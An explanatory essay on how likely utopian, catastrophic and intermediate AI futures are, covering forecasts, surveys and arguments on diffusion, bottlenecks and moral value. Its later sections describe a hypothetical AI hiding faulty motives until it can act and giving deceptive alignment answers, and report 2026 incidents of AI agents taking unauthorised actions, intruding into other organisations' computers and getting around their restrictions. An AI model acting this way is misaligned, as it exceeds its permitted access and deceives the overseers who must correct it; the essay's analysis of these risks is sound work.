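# How likely are utopian and catastrophic AI outcomes? The case for intermediate futures, the estimation of extreme ones, and the risk of understating catastrophe

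## What do "heaven" and "hell" mean in forecasts about AI?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day make human life far better than it has ever been, or end it. Researchers disagree about how likely each outcome is, and many expect something in between. They disagree partly about machines and institutions, and partly because they define their terms differently. People give probabilities for "utopia", "doom", "takeover" or "apocalypse", but two people who use the same word often mean different events.

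Joel Garreau, a journalist at the Washington Post, named the extremes heaven and hell in his book *Radical Evolution* (2005). The book covers genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology as well as AI, and Garreau expected these technologies to reinforce one another and alter human nature. Its prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, lays out three scenarios. In the Heaven Scenario, something "far more grand than its motley self" replaces humanity within two generations. In the Hell Scenario, humanity meets a catastrophic end within about 25 years. The Prevail Scenario has no fixed ending. People shape the result by slowing some technologies and speeding up others, with many setbacks.

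Garreau made the inventor Ray Kurzweil the spokesman for Heaven and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, the spokesman for Hell. The charge that optimists understate the danger is much older than today's AI systems. Joy had already made it against Kurzweil in Wired's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), where he described reading Kurzweil's account of a near-immortal humanity merged with robots and feeling sure that Kurzweil was "understating the probability of a bad outcome along this path".

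Prevail differs from Heaven and Hell over who controls the outcome. It leaves open how good that outcome will be, and it could be splendid. In the chapter *Prevail*, Garreau writes that the view of its spokesman, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, is "not some middle vision" between Kurzweil's and Joy's. Lanier expects radical change too, but he rejects the idea that a curve of technical progress fixes the outcome. Computing power may grow exponentially while its effect on society does not, because people decide what to do with it. Thompson (2007), in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present*, later called Prevail the "middle-of-the-road" perspective anyway, between a Heaven too blissful and a Hell too pernicious.

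Garreau did not offer the scenarios as forecasts. He thought the future usually combines all the stories people construct about it, and he called it "dangerously wrong" to assign probabilities to scenarios and then ignore the ones that seem unlikely, citing Pearl Harbor as an example of what an improbable event can do. In *The future of humankind*, a review for Scientific American, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) found the scenarios "not very carefully delineated" and could not tell whether Garreau meant all of them as separate possibilities. The Hell chapter also combined different kinds of worry, so a single probability for "Hell" would mean very little. Joy feared direct threats to human survival, such as bioterrorism, whereas Leon Kass, who chaired President Bush's Council on Bioethics, feared that the quest for technological mastery would erode human dignity.

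### Drawing the lines

Forecasts need more precise definitions than Garreau's. A Heaven outcome is a future in which AI makes human life extremely good, far better than ordinary economic and medical progress would make it. A Hell outcome is a future in which AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or lasting misery on a comparable scale. An Intermediate outcome is any future between the two.

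Intermediate outcomes can include great benefits and severe harms. An outcome is Intermediate if AI cures most cancers but leaves a third of the workforce unemployed, or if a war with AI weapons kills millions but societies recover. Researchers use "disempowerment" to mean humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, with or without extinction. This counts as Hell even if people go on living comfortably. Researchers also use "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction or any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Someone who would be content under kindly machine rulers will object to this classification, and Garreau's own Heaven, in which a grander successor replaces humanity, is hard to place in it.

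Some forecasters sort futures by the size of AI's effect rather than its value. *A Medium Scenario* (2025), a sketch of the next few years of AI, uses "low" for futures in which new AI has little effect, "medium" for large effects that stop short of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and "high" for superintelligence, whether it brings utopia, dystopia or extinction. Heaven and Hell therefore both count as "high". Predicting a medium future means predicting a limit on what AI can do, but a person can expect an Intermediate outcome without believing in such a limit.

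*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, divides the possibilities more finely. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls, perhaps because costs rise too fast, and AI ends up like nuclear power, useful but well short of its early promise. Futurama and AI-Dystopia both assume a change as large as the industrial revolution, with AI still a tool under human control. In Futurama, AI reduces poverty and widens access to healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, it extends surveillance, destroys jobs, enriches a tiny elite and removes an old check on oppression, people's ability to refuse orders. Singularia and Paperclipalypse assume machines that improve themselves without human help. These machines act like benevolent gods in Singularia and wipe out humanity in Paperclipalypse, through hostility or indifference.

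Singularia is a Heaven outcome and Paperclipalypse a Hell outcome, while AI-Fizzle and Futurama are Intermediate. AI-Dystopia could be Hell or Intermediate, depending on how bad it gets and whether anyone can undo it. Aaronson and Barak assign no probabilities to the five scenarios. They deliberately chose extreme cases and allow for mixtures and for movement from one world to another. They also grant that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, much as they already disagree about present-day technological civilisation. When John Preskill asked in the comments where the world of cyborgs was, Aaronson answered that it probably belonged under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one considers life as a cyborg heaven, hell or neither.

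A commenter in a thread on the web forum LessWrong, *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, objected that choosing representative worlds to be very different from one another gives a skewed impression of the categories they represent. The objection is fair and also applies to Garreau's scenarios. A vivid name makes a future easier to imagine but no more probable, and much of the probability may lie in futures that resemble none of the named ones.

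### Why one forecaster can hold several numbers

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and earlier ran OpenAI's team for aligning language models with human intentions. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and in 2023 he answered several versions of the question together. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

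| Event | Christiano's probability, 2023 | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by systems that humans build, 7% by smarter systems that AI builds later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without takeover, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

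Christiano held all of these beliefs at once, and they do not conflict. Yet a journalist could have accurately reported his "probability of doom" as either 11% or 46%. The figure rises from 11% to 22% when it includes AI takeovers that most people survive. Christiano thought life under AI rule need not be terrible, though he expected such a world to be pretty bad on average because humanity would have given up control over its destiny. The figure rises to 46% when it also includes disasters in which AI speeds up change and something else causes the damage.

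On the definitions above, Christiano's figures put the probability of a Hell outcome between 22% and 46%. The 22% is the probability of AI takeover, all of which counts as Hell. How much of the next 24 points counts depends on whether one blames AI for a war or dystopia that follows its arrival, and on how bad the dystopia is. The remaining 54% covers every future that humanity has not irreversibly spoiled within the ten years, including ones that fall short of Heaven, and Christiano did not say how many of these futures he expected to be wonderful.

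He told readers to treat the percentages as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his daily work. He did not recommend deferring to that estimate, let alone the others.

Headlines are rarely this careful. Christiano told the Bankless podcast that he saw a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans die, and Al-Sibai's headline, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, gave only the upper end. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported his appointment as the institute's head of AI safety and introduced him as having once predicted a 50% chance of doom. The 50% figure was for the broader possibility of doom at some point shortly after AI reaches human level, and the article quoted the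 10–20% estimate further down.

The table gives Christiano's views from 2023. In September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

### Most likely, median and mean

Even once "heaven" and "hell" are defined, "what should we expect from AI?" has more than one correct answer. A hypothetical example with 100 equally likely futures can illustrate this. Each future gets one of six grades for how good it is, with 0 for a world about as good as the present one. Surveys of AI researchers have used five grades, from extremely good to extremely bad.

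| Kind of future | Number out of 100 | Score of each |
|---|---|---|
| Hell | 5 | −1,000 |
| Worse than today | 10 | −10 |
| Little changed | 30 | 0 |
| Moderately better | 25 | +10 |
| Much better | 25 | +30 |
| Heaven | 5 | +100 |

The mode, or most likely outcome, is "little changed", with 30 futures. The median is the middle score when the futures are ranked from worst to best. The first 45 are "little changed" or worse, so the 50th and 51st are both "moderately better" and the median is +10. The mean is the sum of all the scores, −3,600, divided by 100. This gives −36, although 85 of the 100 futures are at least as good as the present.

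Five futures pull the mean down that far. They form the lower tail of the distribution, the far end where outcomes are extreme and usually improbable. If a Hell future scored −100 instead of −1,000, the mean would rise to +9, but the most likely outcome and the median would not change, because neither depends on how bad the worst cases are. The mean therefore depends heavily on a score that nobody knows how to set. When the scores represent the value of outcomes, the mean is also the expected value, an average that weights each outcome by its probability and that people use to compare policies.

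The most likely outcome also depends on how finely one divides the futures. With three classes, Intermediate is the most likely, with 90 futures out of 100, but with six grades, the most likely grade has only 30. A forecaster who says that an Intermediate outcome is the most likely has chosen a wide category, which is more probable because it covers more futures.

Now suppose that a different set of 100 futures, ranked from worst to best, has 45 Hell, 10 Intermediate and 45 Heaven. This forecast is two-peaked, because most of the probability is near the extremes. The median future is still Intermediate, since the 50th and 51st futures are both Intermediate, but an Intermediate outcome has only a 10% chance. A median in the middle of the range is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster expects a middling future, and the spread of the probability has to be checked too. A group's averaged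 forecast can also have two peaks when no member's forecast does, as happens if half the members are certain of Heaven and half are certain of Hell.

### By when, and on what condition

A probability for an extreme outcome also needs a date. The chance that something has happened by a given year can only grow as the year moves later, so a 5% risk of extinction by 2040 and a 20% risk by 2150 may express the same opinion. Garreau gave Hell about 25 years and Heaven two generations, so the two scenarios are awkward to compare. The five worlds of Aaronson and Barak have no deadline, and people who later tried to bet on them had to supply one. Manifold's play-money market *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* runs to 2150, and according to its description, a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus uses 2050.

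Christiano's ten years begin when someone builds powerful AI, so his 46% reads most naturally as a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event happens. Turning it into a forecast for a particular year requires a second probability, that powerful AI arrives by a given date. For example, if powerful AI has an even chance of arriving by 2040, and the 46% holds whatever the arrival date, then the probability that humanity has spoiled its future by 2050 is at least half of 46%, or 23%. Someone who thinks powerful AI is a century away can accept the same 46% and consider that outcome much less likely by 2050.

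Even forecasts in a single list can be hard to compare if they cover different time periods. A reader of Christiano's figures divided the 11% for mass death in a takeover by the 22% for takeover, which seems to show that half of all takeovers would kill most people. The reader then noticed that the 11% had a ten-year limit and the 22% did not, so the share could be higher. Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views were not precise enough to distinguish the two.

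Survey questions are often conditional on high-level machine intelligence being built at all. The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers use that term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other conditions go unstated, most importantly how much people will do to prevent a disaster. Christiano's 2023 estimates assumed realistic efforts at prevention, and they included a 15% chance of takeover by human-built systems. He raised that to about 50% when asked about a world in which nobody tried to avoid a takeover, and thought the chance of an eventual takeover might reach 80–90% if the neglect went on indefinitely and nothing else went wrong first. He added that the meaning of "no effort" matters a lot, because even a company that only wants a working product will do some of the safety work.

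## Why do many researchers expect something in between?

Many researchers who expect an Intermediate outcome think AI will change the world a great deal, but slowly or unevenly enough to avoid both Heaven and Hell. They give four main reasons: people take up new technology slowly, the work that AI cannot speed up holds back the rest, people with opposed interests block one another, and weak AI systems fail in ways that teach people to handle stronger ones. Some add that humanity has survived every technology so far, or that a catastrophe needs many steps to succeed in a row, but those points are about how to calculate a probability.

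### Slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They expect AI to transform the economy over several decades. They think utopian and dystopian forecasts both treat AI as something like a separate species, and they reject that idea.

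Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between methods (technical advances that let AI do more kinds of task), applications (products that use those methods) and adoption (people and organisations starting to use the products). In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides adoption into early adoption and adaptation, and uses software to illustrate the whole sequence. A large language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. Adaptation comes last, when software becomes so easy to make that everyone has programs tailored to them.

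A better model speeds up only the first stage. Users still have to learn what a product is good for, firms have to reorganise work around it, and legislators may have to change the law. Electrification followed the same pattern. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes how factories switched to electric motors gradually, while their owners redesigned layouts and production processes to suit them. Measurable productivity gains took decades.

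Narayanan and Kapoor present slow change as their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A median in the middle of the range is weak evidence about the tails, as the hypothetical sets of 100 futures showed. Their forecast also covers only the next few decades. They expect AI to become far more advanced than it is today and say they do not know what comes after that. Someone could accept their forecast and still think Heaven or Hell likely in the century that follows.

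Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the essay a few months later in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), partly because interest in it had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 model disappointed people. They thought these new readers had misunderstood it, since the essay's timelines never depended on AI progress stalling. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving fast, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system, which cannot remove them by improving its own design. News of more capable models or higher benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence against their thesis, which has to be tested by looking at how people use AI.

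The two sides read the usage data differently. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) that 40% of US employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. It estimates that the internet took around five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures count people with access to a tool and ignore what they do with it. They point out that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used those models on any given day.

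The speed of adoption also varies a lot by sector. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants spread widely among software developers within one to four years of release, whereas medical systems that match human diagnosticians in research often need another three to five years before hospitals use them widely. The delay in medicine is real but much shorter than "decades".

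The pace matters because a slow change gives people time to adjust. Esposito and Zhang, who both work at the AI company micro1, built a model of the labour market to compare sudden and gradual gains in AI efficiency. In the model, a sudden gain immediately cuts hired hours by 4.6%. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. They also looked at job creation and job losses up to early 2026, and found no sign that industries more exposed to language models were faring differently. They admit that this is weak evidence, since their model predicts this result under slow adoption, but it would also appear if AI had no effect on payrolls.

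The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and others from the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI improves itself to superhuman level within a few years. They respond to the essay's evidence from high-stakes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistics. Alexander's team thinks this evidence covers the most cautious institutions, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI is adopted. They point to doctors, who started using ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to approve a diagnostic system. One study found that 76% of doctors had used it in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a different survey, in which about 12% of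 doctors in 2024 used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before.

Better surveys might settle that dispute, but not the more important one about whose adoption matters. Alexander's team cares mainly about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. A hospital that takes 20 years to adopt AI does not slow a company that uses its own models to do AI research.

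Narayanan and Kapoor have made some concessions on this point. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that bottlenecks delay both good and bad effects. The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepted their view of the labour market but rejected their view of the dangers. Their reply, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, concedes part of his point, acknowledging that an attacker can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. Their case against catastrophic misuse therefore rests instead on the hope that defenders can keep up with attackers. In September 2026 they added, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise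 while companies are still developing and testing a model.

Slow diffusion of AI delays an extreme outcome only if that outcome has to pass through slow institutions. Utopian outcomes mostly do, because cures and cheap goods have to reach billions of people. Several routes to catastrophe bypass those institutions. If a small group of attackers, or an AI system inside the company that built it, can cause a catastrophe directly, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms does not protect against it.

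### Bottlenecks

Even an organisation that adopts AI overnight cannot speed up everything it does. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI often speeds up steps that were not the bottleneck, because earlier technology had already made the easy gains there. The bottleneck itself tends to be hard to speed up, often because of regulation.

Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI can speed up 80 days of the work, but the other 20 are spent waiting for laboratory results and a planning permit.

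| Speed of AI on its 80 days | Length of the project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 60 days | 1.7 times |
| 10 times as fast | 28 days | 3.6 times |
| 100 times as fast | 20.8 days | 4.8 times |
| Instant | 20 days | 5 times |

In general, if AI cannot speed up a share *s* of the work and does the rest *k* times as fast, the whole goes 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast. As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*s*, which is 5 when *s* is 20%. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Because of this limit, AI can improve enormously without much visible effect. Going from 10 times as fast to 100 times would be a major technical advance, but it would save this project only about a week.

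The limit depends entirely on the slow share, *s*. If *s* falls from 20% to 5%, the limit rises from 5 times to 20 times, and at 1% it is 100 times. The bottleneck argument therefore holds only if the slow share stays large. AI might shrink it by learning to do the slow work too, for example through robots, or people might bypass the obstacle, as patients do when they consult a chatbot instead of waiting for an appointment. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that future systems could learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, in which case today's productivity figures would be a poor guide to their effects. Some steps look harder to remove than others. A trial that follows patients as they age for ten years can't be sped up by more intelligence, though AI might make the trial unnecessary.

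A fivefold limit also leaves room for rapid growth. An economy whose output rose fivefold in 25 years would grow by more than 6% a year, well above anything the United States has sustained in recent decades. Predicting an ordinary-looking future therefore requires assuming slow adoption as well as bottlenecks, which is roughly what economists do.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours on average. The median forecast in each group was for the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year up to 2030, compared with the 2.0% or so that government agencies and private forecasters typically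 expect. Economists forecast this modest growth even though, on average, they gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress in AI capabilities by 2030.

The forecasts for rapid progress are more surprising. In that scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, at no greater cost than human labour, and automated researchers do years of research in months or even days. Economists gave it a 14% chance. If it happened, the experts expected growth to rise to around 4% a year, close to the US average of 4.06% between 1951 and 1973. Median forecasts for the late 2040s were 3.5% among economists, 4.0% among superforecasters and 5.3% among AI specialists. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half the fall, or about 10 million jobs. On these forecasts, even AI that surpasses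 people at most tasks would lead to an Intermediate outcome, with growth similar to that of the post-war boom and far fewer people working.

In their written explanations, the economists mostly cited slow and uneven diffusion, with electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres.

These forecasts have limitations. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited completed the survey, and the final sample included only two economists from their "well-known" category. The median forecasts also come with wide ranges. Under rapid progress, the typical economist gave a one-in-ten chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1% and a one-in-ten chance that it would be above 7%. GDP growth is also a poor measure of the difference between Heaven and Hell, because a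 forecaster who sees a 10% chance of human extinction by 2050 can still give a median growth forecast of 3.5%. A few economists mentioned existential risk as a possible drag on growth.

The survey is more useful for showing why experts disagree. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Much of the dispute is therefore about bottlenecks and diffusion. Earlier studies that they review reach very different answers. Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI can profitably take over few tasks in the near term, estimates that it will add about 0.07 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu give roughly even odds that AI able to replace human labour across the board would bring explosive growth by 2100.

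### Opposed interests

An extreme outcome would kill many people or leave them worse off than they could have been, and people resist such outcomes. Firms, governments and voters want different things from AI, and each can obstruct the others.

Heaven would require someone to share out the gains from AI, and people already disagree about how. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 37% of economists supported a universal basic income and only 14% a job guarantee, while the general public supported both. Rivalry can also use up the gains before anyone shares them. If AI makes one side's lawyers twice as productive, the other side buys the same tools and the lawsuit gets longer. Narayanan and Kapoor see this pattern in legal services and scientific research. They also note that air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not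 modernising it have become clear.

Opposition might block Hell in a similar way. A company that tried to seize lasting power with AI would face competitors with similar systems, as well as courts, police and armies. AI systems might also obstruct one another. Alexander made this point in an earlier essay on his blog, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023). He imagined two machines, one with the goal of filling the world with sugar crystals and the other with protein crystals. They have no more reason to unite against humanity than communists and fascists have to unite against a government, and each might find people a better partner than the other machine. If millions of AI systems did plan a revolt, they would probably have to discuss it at length, and people could notice.

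All this assumes a rough balance of power. If one company, state or AI system gets far enough ahead, it can ignore the others' objections. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, worries less about extinction than about people using AI to oppress and kill other people, which one might expect if the balance fails. Some evidence suggests that the balance holds for now. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, and that rival states can catch up about as quickly. But this short gap also gives more attackers access to dangerous capabilities.

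Even with a balance of power, obstruction is much better at preventing Heaven than Hell. A legislature has to pass a universal basic income, but someone can release an engineered virus without anyone's permission. Rivals can also push each other towards danger. A company that would like to slow down may carry on because its competitors will not stop, and states that check each other's power sometimes go to war.

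Opposing interests can also block safety measures. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, by which they mean spreading defences across society so that it can withstand attacks and recover from them. This needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they complain that decades of accumulated veto points have left the US government bad at all three. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that people on both sides of the AI debate support, such as auditing and legal protection for safety researchers.

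### Warning and correction

People usually make new technologies safer by watching them fail. Alexander applied this idea to AI in a 2023 essay. He accepted for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI could one day want something inhuman and invent a weapon to kill everyone, and he put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at about 33%.

Alexander's case for survival depends on weaker AIs arriving before one that could kill everyone. To kill everyone, an AI would have to invent such a weapon alone and in secret, while people tried to detect it and shut it down. Not even Einstein or von Neumann was clever enough for that, so he expects several intermediate generations of AI first, including some as clever as the greatest human scientists. These systems would be "sort of" on humanity's side, at least enough to do useful work, and would have every advantage that the dangerous AI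 lacks, such as plentiful computing power and help from human researchers.

He saw several ways the intermediate generations could prevent catastrophe. They might solve the alignment problem, that of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Engineers might learn from each generation's failures in time to fix the next, or the failures might frighten people into slowing down. These systems might also be close enough in ability to the dangerous machine to defend against it. For example, if they noticed that a certain virus could be made into a weapon, they could develop vaccines before a hostile AI could use it.

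Alexander then gave the opposing argument himself. Suppose an intermediate AI has faulty motives and is clever enough to know that people would retrain it if they found out. It has good reason to behave perfectly until it can get away with acting on those motives, like a spy who spends years as a model citizen. If people ask it to solve alignment, it can give them a convincing but wrong answer. People would keep finding and fixing faults in AI systems too stupid to hide them, while missing the more important faults in systems clever enough to do so.

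The correction argument fails if dangerous systems can hide their faults until it is too late. It also fails if AI improves in a sudden leap, because the intermediate generations would be missing or too short-lived to help. The argument also depends on people responding to the warnings they get, and Alexander was not very optimistic that they would. He could imagine people catching one treacherous machine and deciding that all the others of the same kind were fine.

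The events of 2026 provide a partial test. Over several months, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI and Anthropic took actions that nobody had authorised, including intrusions into other organisations' computers. In their September essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these incidents support their view of AI as a continuous development, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. But they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and say that known methods would have prevented the most prominent incident. They leave open whether companies will change their behaviour.

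Some responses came within about two weeks. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It also shelved a model planned for public release in October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026).

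These responses support the correction argument. The warnings came before any catastrophe, and a leading company interrupted its most valuable work because of them, despite commercial pressure to continue.

However, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had already paused some of its training for two weeks that month. In September another agent got around its restrictions, so the first correction was not enough, and it is too early to know whether the second will be. OpenAI decides for itself when to resume. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

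AI safety researchers and security specialists also disagree about what went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the safety researchers mostly see a failure of alignment and expect it to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly, whereas the security specialists mostly see companies that neglected ordinary precautions. Better precautions may be enough if the security specialists are right, but if the safety researchers are right, those precautions could stop today's clumsy agents and miss more capable ones that hide what they are doing. The incidents of 2026 cannot settle this disagreement, because people know only about the agents they caught.

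## Why might utopia be unlikely even without a catastrophe?

Bottlenecks and slow adoption can delay the benefits of AI, but they don't limit how large those benefits eventually become. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made one of the most detailed cases that they could be enormous. Even then, utopia may not follow, partly because the benefits may not reach everyone. Some philosophers add that a world with everything Amodei describes could still fall far short of what was possible.

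### The optimistic case

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei describes the five to ten years after someone builds what he calls powerful AI. This is a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doesn't expect it to transform the world overnight, because cells grow at their own pace, data may be missing, and laws and habits change slowly. For each kind of problem, he therefore asks how much extra intelligence would help, given the other limits on progress.

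Amodei thinks AI would help a great deal in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as frequent, 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into five or ten. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

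On this basis, Amodei expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, cut cancer by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so he considers another doubling "on trend". This is the weakest step in his argument, because the earlier gain came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, while the next would have to come from slowing ageing. He acknowledges this difference but still relies on the trend.

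He is less confident about everything else. His "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20% a year. Ten years of such growth would raise sub-Saharan Africa's output per head from about $2,000 to about $12,400, close to China's current level, if the population stayed constant. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour peace or democracy, since it also improves propaganda and surveillance. He calls the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". In the long run he expects AI to become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense, and he does not claim to know what should replace it.

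Amodei describes what could happen "if everything goes right", but he gives no probability for that and says he does not know whether such a world is realistic. That world requires success in medicine, development, politics and the economy, and he is confident mainly about medicine. He published a sequel about the risks in January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he worries that governments, technology companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong, but remains optimistic that humans will get through the transition.

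### A narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that even if everything goes right, humanity could still lose most of the value it might have achieved. They wrote the essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the long-term future go well.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which extinction scores 0 and the "best feasible future" scores 1. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only one future in 10,000 would be better. A "mostly-great" future scores at least 0.5, and a "eutopia", or near-best future, at least 0.9. The scores are defined by gambles, so a future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Anyone who gives a wonderful world less than 0.5 must therefore prefer the coin toss to getting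 that world for certain. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious.

Their main example is a world they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

They think even this world could have a serious moral flaw that its inhabitants do not notice. Past societies practised slavery and subjugated women, and often even the victims did not recognise the wrong. Today people keep tens of billions of farm animals in misery each year. A future society might make a comparable mistake about digital minds. If people own them as they own software, the injustice could be enormous. If digital minds get the vote, they could soon outnumber humans and control society, which would be a disaster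 if human values have some special importance.

Other choices also depend on disputed moral questions. A civilisation could fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. This is close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but if those other things matter too, the future has lost almost everything of value. Staying in one solar system could also be a mistake, because it wastes billions of galaxies if every additional happy life adds value. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not say which answers are right, but they argue that there is often no safe choice that every reasonable moral view would accept.

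### Multiplying the factors

To show how one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent future, they suggest treating its value as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If there are ten factors and each reaches 80% of its best possible level, the average is 80%, but the product is about 11% (0.8^10).

| Levels of the ten factors | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 80% | 11% |
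| All at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| All at 95% | 95% | 60% |
| All at 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 10% |

To reach half of the best possible value, all ten factors have to average at least 93%. A eutopia requires about 99%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an example in which five independent factors are drawn at random, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average value of a future is then about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others scores only 0.034. They take the 99.9th percentile, about 0.48, as the best feasible future, and count a future as mostly great if it achieves at least half of that. On these assumptions, only about 1.5% of futures would be mostly great.

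The model illustrates their argument but is not evidence for it, because nobody has measured or counted these factors. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future could be worth around 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. About 200 factors at 80% each would be enough. The argument cannot provide a probability, since its result can be 11% or practically zero depending on how finely someone divides up the good.

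The conclusion depends just as much on whether the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well may also be wise about freedom and the use of space. With ten independent factors, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average product is about 0.1%. If a single underlying quality, such as wisdom, sets all ten at the same level, the average rises to about 9%. Mostly-great futures would then be much more likely, though still unusual.

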